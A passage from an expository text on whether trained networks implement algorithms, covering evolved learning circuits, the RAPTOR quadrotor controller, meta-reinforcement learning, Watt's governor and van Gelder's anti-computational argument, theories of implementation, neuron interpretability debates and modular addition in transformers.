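Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, studied a circuit small enough to show how this switching can work. They based their task on experiments in which sea slugs learn which foods they can eat. A simulated animal smells one of two foods and either opens its mouth or keeps it closed. After a delay, it receives a positive or negative signal depending on whether its response was correct. In environment A only the first food is edible, and in environment B only the second. The environment can change without warning.

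On random sequences, an animal is right half the time if it always responds to a smell in the same way, or if it ignores the smell and repeats whatever action last brought a positive signal. To do better, it has to combine the smell, the action and the result. It can then correct its response to both foods after one mistake, because if one food has become inedible, the other must have become edible.

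Phattanasri and colleagues evolved recurrent networks with fixed weights for this task, and eight of ten searches with three-neuron networks succeeded. The best network scored 99.97 per cent on sequences of ten trials, not counting the unavoidable mistake after each change of environment. It also passed tests on some sequences of up to 50 trials, though the sequences used during evolution had at most eight.

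They then worked out from the network's equations where its activity would settle under each input. With no input, the network has two stable resting states. It stays near one in environment A and near the other in environment B, so which state it is near serves as its memory of the environment. A smell temporarily moves the activity in a direction that depends on where it started, so the same smell can open the mouth in one environment and close it in the other. A negative signal after a mistake pushes the activity across to the other resting state.

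When Phattanasri and colleagues recorded the activity at the end of each smell and each positive or negative signal, the recordings fell into eight clusters. The movements between clusters formed a finite state machine, like the one van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their odd-ones networks. Different searches produced different machines, but all reduced to the same minimal machine for the task. This analysis goes further than a probe, because the circuit's own equations explain how one state leads to the next. But the machine describes only normal operation and does not predict how the circuit would respond to large disturbances. The circuit may also be unable to hold some states for long.

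The circuit switches between two responses that evolution has already built in, and some would hesitate to call this learning. Phattanasri and colleagues raise this objection and ask how many alternatives would be enough to qualify. With three foods, each either edible or not, there would be eight possible sets of responses, and the animal would need three experiences to find the right one. They doubt that there is a sharp boundary between learning and other changes in behaviour.

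### Fixed and changing synapses

Researchers usually associate learning in animals with changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. Phattanasri and colleagues repeated their experiment with networks whose connections strengthened or weakened according to the activity of the neurons they joined. Every search with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 with six neurons succeeded, even though the changing connections should have given these networks an advantage. In the best of these networks, the connections changed about as quickly as the neurons' activity, so they worked like additional state variables. When the researchers restricted the connections to slower changes, no search fully succeeded.

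In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano explain why the two kinds of network can be hard to tell apart. A neuron's input is the product of another neuron's activity and the strength of the connection. Changing either factor can change the input, so to a first approximation it doesn't matter which one stores the information.

One experiment compared networks with fixed connections to networks with changing connections, using a simulated robot that had to find a reward area at one end of a track. After three trials, the reward area moved to the other end. Networks with fixed connections learned this reliably. A typical robot with fixed connections went left by default, turned round when it found no reward there, and went straight to the right on later trials. Only one of ten evolutionary runs with changing connections produced robots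 that solved the task reliably.

The results differed in a second task, in which the robot had to switch on a light and then drive to it. Both kinds of network solved it in simulation with white walls. Blynel and Floreano then made the walls darker, which weakens the signal from the robot's distance sensors. The networks with fixed connections completed the task in only a third of trials with grey walls and one in twenty with black walls, and they also failed on a physical robot. The networks with changing connections were slower in the dark but still worked, and they mostly worked on the physical robot too.

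This doesn't show that fixed weights prevent adaptation to new sensor readings. As Blynel and Floreano point out, the networks with changing connections also had links between their sensory neurons, which may have helped. The two kinds of network also evolved under different conditions. The changing connections started from new random strengths in every test, so evolution favoured networks that could organise themselves from scratch. The fixed networks encountered only white walls, so evolution didn't select them for coping with darker ones. We can expect a network with fixed weights to adapt to a property of its surroundings only if that property varied during training.

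### RAPTOR's thousand teachers

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) applied this principle to quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors. A conventional flight controller needs new settings when the battery or propeller changes, and most learned controllers work on only one machine. RAPTOR is a single network that flies many different quadrotors without retuning.

Its training began with 1,000 simulated quadrotors. They weighed between 20 g and 5 kg, and their maximum thrust was between 1.5 and 5 times their weight. They also varied in how quickly their motors responded and how easily they turned. For each quadrotor, Eschmann and colleagues trained a separate controller, called a teacher, by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the controller's weights to increase a reward. The teachers had no memory and needed none, because each flew only one machine. They also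 received information that a real aircraft usually cannot measure, such as the actual speed of each motor.

A single student network then learned to imitate all the teachers. It flew each simulated quadrotor in runs of 500 steps, or five seconds of flight. At every step, the program computed the four motor commands that the quadrotor's own teacher would have issued, and gradient descent reduced the squared difference between those commands and the student's. The student received the quadrotor's position, orientation and velocities, along with its own previous commands, but nothing that identified the quadrotor or the teacher.

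The student needs memory to make different quadrotors hover. A quadrotor with a maximum thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 hovers at 67 per cent of its maximum thrust, while one with a ratio of 5 hovers at 20 per cent. If the student cannot tell them apart, training on squared error moves its command towards the average, about 43 per cent. Ignoring the motors' delay, the weaker aircraft would then produce only 0.65 times its weight in thrust and accelerate downwards at 3.4 m/s², while the stronger one would produce more than twice its weight and accelerate upwards at 11.4 m/s². The student can estimate the ratio by comparing its recent commands with the resulting changes in velocity, and then correct its thrust.

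The student has 2,084 weights in three layers. The first turns 22 inputs into 16 numbers. The second is a gated recurrent unit, a standard recurrent layer in which some activations control how much of the old state to keep. Its state is 16 numbers, which the third layer turns into four motor commands. The network is small enough to run on the microcontrollers of the smallest quadrotors.

Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train one recurrent network on all the quadrotors by reinforcement learning, without teachers, and saw no sign that it would succeed. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another two.

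### What RAPTOR's state contains

Eschmann and colleagues tested whether the network's state contained information about the aircraft. They recorded 100 new simulated flights for each of the 1,000 quadrotors and trained a linear probe to predict the thrust-to-weight ratio from the state's 16 numbers. On flights held back for testing, the probe explained 95 per cent of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.949), with a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 1.5 to 5. In the example flight they show, the estimate was soon roughly right and improved as the flight went on.

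The network's state came to encode this ratio because the right motor commands depend on it, although training never required the network to report it. The network may not represent mass and thrust separately, since hovering requires only their ratio.

This is good evidence that the information is present, though the flights came from quadrotors that the student had also flown in training. It is weaker evidence that the network uses this particular estimate. Eschmann and colleagues do not report a causal test, which would overwrite the state with one from a more powerful aircraft and check whether the thrust drops accordingly. Some indirect evidence comes from several real quadrotors that received their velocity readings late and bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation with delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds, and they suggest that the network relies on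 changes in velocity to estimate how the aircraft responds. But delayed measurements can make almost any feedback controller oscillate, even if it makes no such estimate.

How the student had to learn to follow moving targets fits their explanation better. The student receives its velocity relative to the target, so a sudden jump in the target's velocity produces the same readings as an impossibly powerful aircraft would. This ambiguity could mislead a controller that infers the aircraft's properties from past readings, but it would not affect one without memory. Eschmann and colleagues therefore included moving targets in half of the training flights.

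### RAPTOR in flight

RAPTOR flew ten real quadrotors, ranging from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with the same network weights. Eschmann and colleagues compared it with a controller trained specifically for one of them, the Crazyflie, on a fast figure-eight course. RAPTOR's average distance from the moving target was 0.19 m, slightly more than the specialised controller's 0.17 m.

They also tested conditions that the student had not encountered in training.

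| Test condition | Training condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible frame | Rigid frames | Stable flight |
| Mixture of two- and three-blade propellers | Four identical propellers | Stable flight, including along a set course |
| Flights of several minutes | Five-second runs | No visible decline |
| Thrust 12 times the weight, in simulation | At most 5 times | Stable, but with a large height error |
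| Late velocity readings | No delay | Up-and-down oscillation on some aircraft |

The height error may occur because the network's state cannot represent a thrust-to-weight ratio far above the training range, so the network keeps applying too much thrust. When Eschmann and colleagues capped the powerful aircraft's thrust at five times its weight, tracking became excellent. RAPTOR also overshoots on very fast courses, probably because it receives no information about where the target will go next.

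Eschmann and colleagues say that the network adapts "within milliseconds", but give no time for any particular aircraft. In training, each step lasted 10 milliseconds and the simulated motors had time constants of at least 30 milliseconds, so the network probably needs tens of milliseconds to gather useful evidence about an aircraft's thrust. In one test, a pilot flew a quadrotor at 4.5 m/s, then switched RAPTOR on in mid-air with its state reset to zero. The network adapted fast enough to gain control before the aircraft crashed.

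### Later work on RAPTOR

Other groups began using and criticising RAPTOR in 2026. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes a drone that follows spoken or written navigation instructions and uses RAPTOR for low-level flight control, without retraining the network for that drone. The *RAPTOR* page in the documentation for PX4, which is open-source flight-control software, lists the network as an experimental module to use at one's own risk.

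*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) points out that RAPTOR handles only flat, symmetrical quadrotors with rotors in an X shape. Its own controller takes a description of the aircraft's shape as input and can fly asymmetric designs and aircraft with six rotors. The paper also claims better performance on conventional quadrotors, but it tested only aircraft within the range of masses and motors used to train its own controller, so the comparison may favour that controller. The description also has to be correct, and it cannot account for a propeller that breaks in flight unless it is updated.

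*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes RAPTOR for the effort of training hundreds of teachers and for not explicitly estimating the outside forces on the aircraft. It proposes one controller with a separate component that estimates those forces. The first criticism is not very strong, since RAPTOR's training takes about a day and a half on a laptop. The second is stronger, because an engineer can check an explicit estimate against a measurement, whereas reading RAPTOR's state requires a probe.

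### Whether a second learning algorithm emerges

RAPTOR's student learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning can also train a recurrent network directly on a family of tasks. The best-known experiments of this kind, by Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind, used bandit problems, in which the network repeatedly chooses between options that each give a reward with an unknown probability. The probabilities change from one problem to the next, and the network receives its previous choice and reward as inputs.

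After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It still tried the options at first and then settled on the better one. The researchers concluded that training the network with one reinforcement learning algorithm had produced a second one, which ran in the network's activations.

Some readers took this as evidence that trained networks tend to develop internal search. A critic in an online discussion of the work argued that a policy that depends on its history is the expected result, because the best choice in a bandit problem depends on past rewards. Any good policy has to keep track of those rewards, and reinforcement learning often finds good policies. The critic accepted that the network learns through its activations but thought this was almost no evidence of search.

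Such learning can require as little as a single counter. Suppose one of two machines, A and B, pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A player keeps a counter s, which starts at zero. It goes up by 1 after a win on A or a loss on B, and down by 1 after a loss on A or a win on B. The player chooses A when s is positive, B when it is negative, and either when it is zero.

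This player wins half the time on the first choice, 82 per cent of the time on the second and third, and 88 per cent on the fourth. A player without memory would win half the time on every choice. A few recurrent units with fixed weights could carry out this rule. The counter also gives the exact odds that A is the better machine, which are always 9^s to 1. The rule is therefore a learning algorithm, an instance of Bayesian inference and a simple policy that depends on its history, and it involves no search.

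Wang and colleagues are right that a new learning procedure can appear and can differ greatly from the one that trained the weights. The counter learns from a single result, whereas training may need many thousands of problems. It also treats a loss on B as evidence for A, which makes sense only because exactly one machine in each problem is good. Similarly, one bad meal changed the evolved feeding circuit's response to both foods.

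The critic is right that such behaviour does not reveal what happens inside the network, but success is less predictable than the argument implies. The best policy for RAPTOR's quadrotors also depends on history, yet direct reinforcement learning failed to find such a policy. Phattanasri and colleagues needed more than 100 evolutionary experiments to develop a method that worked reliably on a task with only two environments. Finding a policy of this kind is therefore evidence about the training method, even if it is little evidence about search.

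Wang and colleagues also tested the network on a task designed to detect planning. The network chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own situation but sometimes to the other option's, and the chance of a reward depends on the situation. Suppose an option leads to its less usual situation and a reward follows. A learner that repeats rewarded choices would choose the same option again. A planner would switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the rewarding situation. The trained network behaved like the planner.

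This rules out the simplest habit, but a network could still produce the same behaviour by counting rewards. It would track which situation has been giving rewards, and its fixed weights would link each situation to the choice that usually leads there. As long as those links stay the same across problems, the network never has to compare possible futures. To find evidence of search, researchers would have to look in the network's activations for predicted outcomes of choices it doesn't make, then change those predictions and see whether its choice changes.

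## The steam-engine governor and whether a control loop is an algorithm

Early factory steam engines ran at uneven speeds because the boiler pressure fluctuated and the load changed whenever workers connected or disconnected a machine. James Watt's centrifugal governor, from the late eighteenth century, corrected for both. In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used it as his main example to argue that minds may not be computers. He denied that the governor's kind of feedback involves any computation, so his argument also applies to networks that control a system by feedback, such as the pole-balancing controllers.

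### How the governor holds the speed

The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms narrows the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the pistons. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

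For a given spindle speed, the arms obey

angle″ = Ω² × cos(angle) × sin(angle) − (g / l) × sin(angle) − r × angle′

The angle is measured from the vertical, Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second, g is 9.8, l is the length of an arm in metres, and r is the friction in the hinges. The first term drives the balls outwards, and the second, gravity, pulls them back. The friction term damps the motion, as the angular-velocity term did for the pole.

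The arms come to rest at the angle where the first two terms cancel, given by cos(angle) = g / (l × Ω²). With arms half a metre long, the angle is 44° at 50 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 60° at 60 rpm.

The governor holds the speed only approximately. A heavier load requires a wider valve opening, so the arms have to settle lower, which they do only if the engine runs slightly slower.

### The computing governor

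Van Gelder compared Watt's device with one that an engineer might design by breaking the task into subtasks. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists the steps from an early version of the argument:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, calculate the valve adjustment that would produce it, and make the adjustment.
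4. Return to step 1.

This machine needs a speedometer, a pressure gauge, devices for the calculations, a motor for the valve, and an executive that runs the steps in order. The speedometer produces a number that represents the speed and passes it to the device that makes the comparison.

Watt's governor does the same job, but van Gelder found no such numbers or separate steps in it. The arms rise, the valve closes and the engine slows at the same time. The timing also differs, because a program specifies the order of its steps but not how long each one takes, whereas the arms' movement depends on the engine's speed at every moment.

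Wheeler points out that most of these differences follow from one of them. Van Gelder took computation to mean the manipulation of representations, so if the governor contains no representations, it cannot compute. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the arms' angle represents the engine's speed.

Van Gelder thought that the arm angle does not represent the engine's speed, partly because the speed changes the angle and the angle also changes the speed, through the valve. He also argued that the two match only when the system has settled. If the load suddenly drops and the engine goes from 50 to 60 revolutions per minute, the arms are at first still near 44°, the angle where they settle at 50. The governor does its most important work in these periods, so he concluded that a match between angle and speed cannot explain how it works.

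He instead described the engine and the governor as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system changes over time according to its current state and a definite rule, usually a set of differential equations. The engine's speed is a setting in the equation for the arms, and the arm angle, through the valve, is a setting in the equation for the engine, so each system continually changes the rule the other follows.

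### What the argument implies for networks

A recurrent network is also a dynamical system, and van Gelder included neural networks in his alternative to computation. If he is right, it may be a mistake to ask which algorithm a pole-balancing network runs, because its equations fully explain its behavior.

The pole-balancing networks, however, do not fit his division well. At every time step, the controller measures, computes and acts, a cycle that van Gelder found missing from Watt's governor. But an engineer could build the same weighted sum from springs and levers, which would act continuously and should keep the pole up just as well. The separate steps come from the digital clock and have little to do with how the controller balances the pole.

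Networks with memory are a harder case for van Gelder. A unit that stores the pole's previous angle holds information that the sensors no longer provide, and RAPTOR's state holds an estimate of a thrust-to-weight ratio that its sensors never measure. The governor's arms, by contrast, are always connected to the engine whose speed they might represent. One could accept van Gelder's view of the arms and still call the stored angle a representation.

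### Three replies to van Gelder

William Bechtel (1998) argued that the arm angle does represent the speed. On his account, something is a representation if it carries information about something else and another part of the system uses it for that reason. The arm angle carries information about the speed, and the valve linkage uses it to set the supply of steam. An engineer explaining why the linkage is attached to the arms would have to mention that their height indicates the speed.

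The causal test for networks supports Bechtel. If a mechanic clamps the arms at 60° while the engine is turning at 50 revolutions per minute, the valve narrows as it would at 60 revolutions per minute, and the engine slows down. Van Gelder's objections also seem too strong, because they would imply that ordinary measuring instruments don't represent what they measure. A thermometer carried from a cold room into a warm one shows the wrong temperature for a while, but it still represents temperature. It also represents temperature when it switches a heater on and off, even though it then influences the temperature it measures.

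Van Gelder could still say that the word "represents" adds nothing to the equations, which already predict every movement. Bechtel answers that the equations describe how the parts move, while the description in terms of representation explains what each part contributes to controlling the speed.

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, accepts that the governor represents nothing, but objects to van Gelder's use of the word "computation". Van Gelder aimed his argument at Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. Eliasmith notes that Newell and Simon regarded symbol systems as only one kind of computer. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks also see themselves as studying computation. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, for example, define a computer as a physical device whose states cause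 transitions to other states. By that definition, both a neural network and a steam governor are computers.

Eliasmith also objects that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend described their model of decision-making, van Gelder's main psychological example, as computational. Van Gelder allowed that dynamical models of the mind might contain representations in the form of trajectories or attractors, the states towards which a system tends. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not then contain representations too.

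Wheeler anticipates part of this reply. One could call the governor an analog computer because it turns engine speeds into valve positions according to a mathematical function. Van Gelder accepted this but said he was attacking a different sense of computation. Wheeler adds that computation defined merely as implementing a function is too weak a notion to explain cognition. He also considers whether the governor is equivalent to a lookup table, and answers that even a table requires separate steps to measure, look up and act.

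In 1998, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that dynamical theories explain how a system changes but not what information its states carry. The decision-making model, for instance, assumes quantities called "attention" and "preference" without explaining how a brain would produce them. Computational theories, in turn, usually begin with symbols and don't explain where the symbols come from. Mitchell thought the real task was to explain how structures that process information arise in dynamical systems without a central controller. She and her colleagues had studied this in cellular automata, which are grids of simple units that each respond only to their neighbours.

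In the evolved feeding circuit, the equations and the finite state machine describe the same three neurons. A network can therefore be a dynamical system and also implement an algorithm, but finding out whether a particular network does so requires analyzing it.

### What implementing an algorithm requires

Churchland and Sejnowski's definition avoids van Gelder's conclusion, but it is too broad, because nearly every physical object has states that cause other states. A useful definition has to specify when an object implements one particular algorithm.

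The simplest account of implementation maps each physical state of the object to a state of the algorithm. The object implements the algorithm if, whenever the algorithm goes from state A to state B, the object goes from a state mapped to A to a state mapped to B.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this requirement rules out almost nothing, because we can choose the mapping after the system has run. Suppose a rock lies in the sun and warms by a tenth of a degree every minute. The odd-ones machine, reading the string 1011, goes through the states 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1.

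| Minute | Temperature of the rock | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 °C | 0 |
| 1 | 15.1 °C | 1 |
| 2 | 15.2 °C | 1 |
| 3 | 15.3 °C | 0 |
| 4 | 15.4 °C | 1 |

If "state 0" means 15.0 or 15.3 °C and "state 1" means any of the other three temperatures, the rock has gone through the right states in the right order. The same relabeling works for any other sequence of states, as long as the rock never returns to an earlier temperature. John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so by this definition the wall is running WordStar. He concluded that observers assign computation to objects, and that it is not a physical property of those objects.

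David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a machine only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. If the third bit had been 0 instead of 1, the string would have been 1001, and the machine would have ended in state 0. The rock would still have warmed to 15.4 °C, which counts as state 1 under the mapping. For the rock to implement the machine, every possible input in every possible state would have to cause the right transition, but the rock doesn't respond to the bits at all.

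This excludes the rock, but Chalmers noticed that it isn't quite enough. A system that records all its inputs responds differently to every string, and we can group its records afterwards to fit a simple automaton. Early in training, van Rossem and Saxe's networks were like this, with a separate state for each training string. If we label the states for odd strings "1" and all the others "0", every transition within the training lengths matches the two-state machine, even though the network is a lookup table.

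Chalmers therefore required more internal structure. An algorithm's state usually has several components, such as the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the algorithm specifies. In the odd-ones network, u, v and s are separate units, and changing one affects the others exactly as the formulas require. A table of strings may have no parts that behave this way.

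On this stricter account, Watt's governor implements a very short procedure in which the speed sets the arm angle and the angle sets the valve. It does not implement van Gelder's program, because no part of it stores a desired speed, calculates a difference or measures the steam pressure. Chalmers accepted that almost everything implements some simple computation and denied only that everything implements every computation. That denial is all we need to ask whether a network runs a particular algorithm.

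### Causal abstraction and arbitrary mappings

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's requirement into a test. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another and choose a mapping from the network's activations to those variables. They then test each variable with interchange interventions and score the network by how often its output after an intervention matches the algorithm's prediction.

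The choice of mapping can make this test trivial too. Suppose a network for four-bit strings has a layer that only copies the four input bits, and the rest of the network works as a 16-row lookup table. A researcher claims that the copying layer contains the variable P, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two bits is 1. The mapping calculates P from those two bits, so P is 1 for the input 1011. Under this mapping, setting P to 0 means changing the first two bits to 00, which makes the string 0011. The table's output for 0011 is "even", which matches the algorithm's output when P is set to 0.

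The network passes every test of this kind, but the mapping calculates P, not the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, proves a general version of this result, which explains how their untrained networks could appear to implement an algorithm. A flexible enough mapping is itself a network, and it can perform the computation that the researcher then credits to the network under study. A linear mapping would avoid the mistake here, because no weighted sum of the first two bits equals P. But it would also miss P in a network that calculated P but stored it in a nonlinear form.

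Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that successfully mapping an algorithm onto a network does not guarantee that the network implements it. They also cite evidence that a circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit the same algorithm. They therefore ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it.

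The method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if the two are equally close on average, and 0 if the network's own variants are always closer.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers barely differed. The different sorting solutions scored 0.43 against one another on average, and only 0.01 against the counting solutions.

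They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier researchers had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These scores agree with the earlier findings but depend on them, because Sun and Toneva made their variants by changing components that those researchers had placed outside the circuits. The method also compares activations by linear transformations, so it still assumes something about how networks encode information.

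### Morrison's proposal

All these tests look for parts of the network that correspond to steps of the algorithm. In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) argues that this search has not been productive. Researchers have found such parts for only a few tasks in a few networks, and he suggests that most networks may not have them. He proposes instead defining a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other tasks.

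One of his examples is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add two, 2x + 2, or add one and double the result, 2(x + 1). Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so testing the network on new numbers can't show which one it uses. They differ in how many changes it takes to make them compute something else.

| The network's algorithm | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
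|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | One | Two |
| 2(x + 1) | Two | One |
| Four memorised answers | Four | Four |

A network that computes 2x + 2 only has to replace the first 2 with a 4 to get 4x + 2. The same change in a network that computes 2(x + 1) gives 4(x + 1), which is 4x + 4. Morrison therefore proposes that a network implements 2x + 2 if it learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, and 2(x + 1) if it learns 4x + 4 faster.

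He trained two networks of the same design on 2x + 2, starting from different random weights, and then retrained each on six other formulas. One learned formulas such as 4x + 4 and 8x + 8 faster, and the other learned formulas such as 4x + 2 and 8x + 2 faster. By his definition, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse is true of the second. The experiment shows that retraining can reveal differences between networks that behave nearly the same.

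It is less certain whether that difference is a difference in algorithm. Morrison accepts that on his definition the algorithm depends partly on the learning rule. Two identical networks with frozen weights could then be running different algorithms because their learning rules differ, even though neither will be trained again. Watt's governor has no learning rule, so the definition does not settle the question for it.

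The number of changes also depends on how one writes the algorithm. The formula 2(x + 1) is the same as 2(1x + 1). If the 1 in front of the x counts as a number that training can adjust, changing it to 2 gives 2(2x + 1), which is 4x + 2. This takes one change, whereas Morrison counts two. In a real network, every input has a weight that training can adjust, even if that weight is 1. The definition therefore needs a way to decide which adjustable numbers belong to the algorithm, which is close to the problem of finding the right parts.

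### Whether neurons have readable meanings

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons in modern networks are mostly readable, which counts against Morrison's premise that networks rarely have identifiable parts. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, and had earlier helped popularise the opposite view. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they have more concepts than neurons. Their standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

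Cammarata now says that this neuron detects V-shapes. He attributes many other odd combinations to how neurons grow during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's main estimate, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. He warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

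In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL to be interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. The more relevant figure is about 70 per cent, which is the share of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. Even that increase may come partly from a different standard for what counts as one meaning.

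Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the example neurons still seemed to have more than one. The Hindustan Times reports a further worry that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does will still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron may also do something in combination with others that its own description does not suggest.

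Nanda's complaint about loose definitions resembles the objection about the rock. Anyone can join unrelated things with "or" and call the result one meaning, just as anyone can call 15.0 or 15.3 °C a single state. A good description has to predict cases that nobody used to write it. The V-shape description does fairly well here, because the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

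Cammarata and his colleagues tested descriptions more systematically in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). An AI model used short descriptions of neurons to predict whether each neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. They found that most neurons have one role or one that clearly dominates, but some have several.

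Other groups have reached related conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate a model's concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

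The number of neurons involved is still a serious obstacle. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 per cent of activations in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. The group had not yet tested the 90 per cent claim itself.

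These findings weaken Morrison's suggestion that networks lack meaningful parts, but they don't show the steps of an algorithm. A network with one neuron for every possible string of bits would be perfectly readable, yet it would be a lookup table. Researchers would still have to explain how one neuron's value produces the next, which is most of the work when hundreds of thousands of neurons are active for each token.

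### Selection and control

If a network carries out a procedure, that procedure may be a simple feedback rule or a search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation that people often confuse. A selection process tries candidates, gets a score for each and returns the best one. Only the final choice matters, so bad candidates do no harm. A control process has a single attempt. For example, a guided missile follows one path, and each turn limits where it can go next.

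A controller can use selection. A chess program is a controller because it has one game to play and cannot take moves back, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible ones. The Q-learning system for pole balancing similarly compared 26 forces before every push. Selection can also produce a controller that contains no selection. NEAT tried thousands of networks and kept the best, but the networks it found simply responded to their measurements.

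Demski has no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control, and tests several. Accurate feedback doesn't separate the two. Selection often gets accurate scores for its candidates, but many search methods work with noisy ones, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. The idea that every choice in control has real consequences works better. It explains why he classes a bandit problem as control even though the same options are available every time, because each bad choice loses a reward. But he counts evolution as selection, and it also has to work as it goes along.

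Demski also observes that calling something a selection process describes its internal workings, whereas calling it a controller mostly describes what it achieves, so good control is not evidence of search. An influential definition of a learned optimiser requires internal search and therefore excludes pure controllers. He doubts that it should exclude them, because a system can steer powerfully towards a goal without comparing options. His example is a living plant, which he describes as something like a very complex thermostat.

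An ordinary thermostat is a controller. It measures the temperature and turns the heater on when the room is too cold, without considering other actions. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact, much as Watt's arms move the valve. A digital thermostat reads a sensor, compares the number with a stored target and switches the heater. Van Gelder would say that only the digital one computes, but for Demski both are controllers and neither performs selection. If an engineer built a thermostat that simulated the next hour for several heater settings and picked the best, it would perform selection, though a person in the room might never notice the difference.

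## Addition in a small transformer and in large language models

Researchers have studied how addition works inside small transformers trained only on addition modulo a fixed number and inside large language models that learned to add from text. The small transformers represent numbers as points on a circle, although researchers still disagree about one step of the method. Language models seem to combine several partial methods, and it is less clear that these amount to an algorithm.

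### Numbers as angles

In addition modulo p, counting starts again from 0 when a total reaches p, as on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a transformer trained to add modulo 113. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Every number is a separate token without digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 58 comes after 57.

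They concluded that the trained network adds a and b in three steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, A = 2πka/p and B = 2πkb/p, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives every candidate answer c a score, which is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over a few values of k.

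The whole number k is a frequency. It sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p wind around the circle. For each k, the cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

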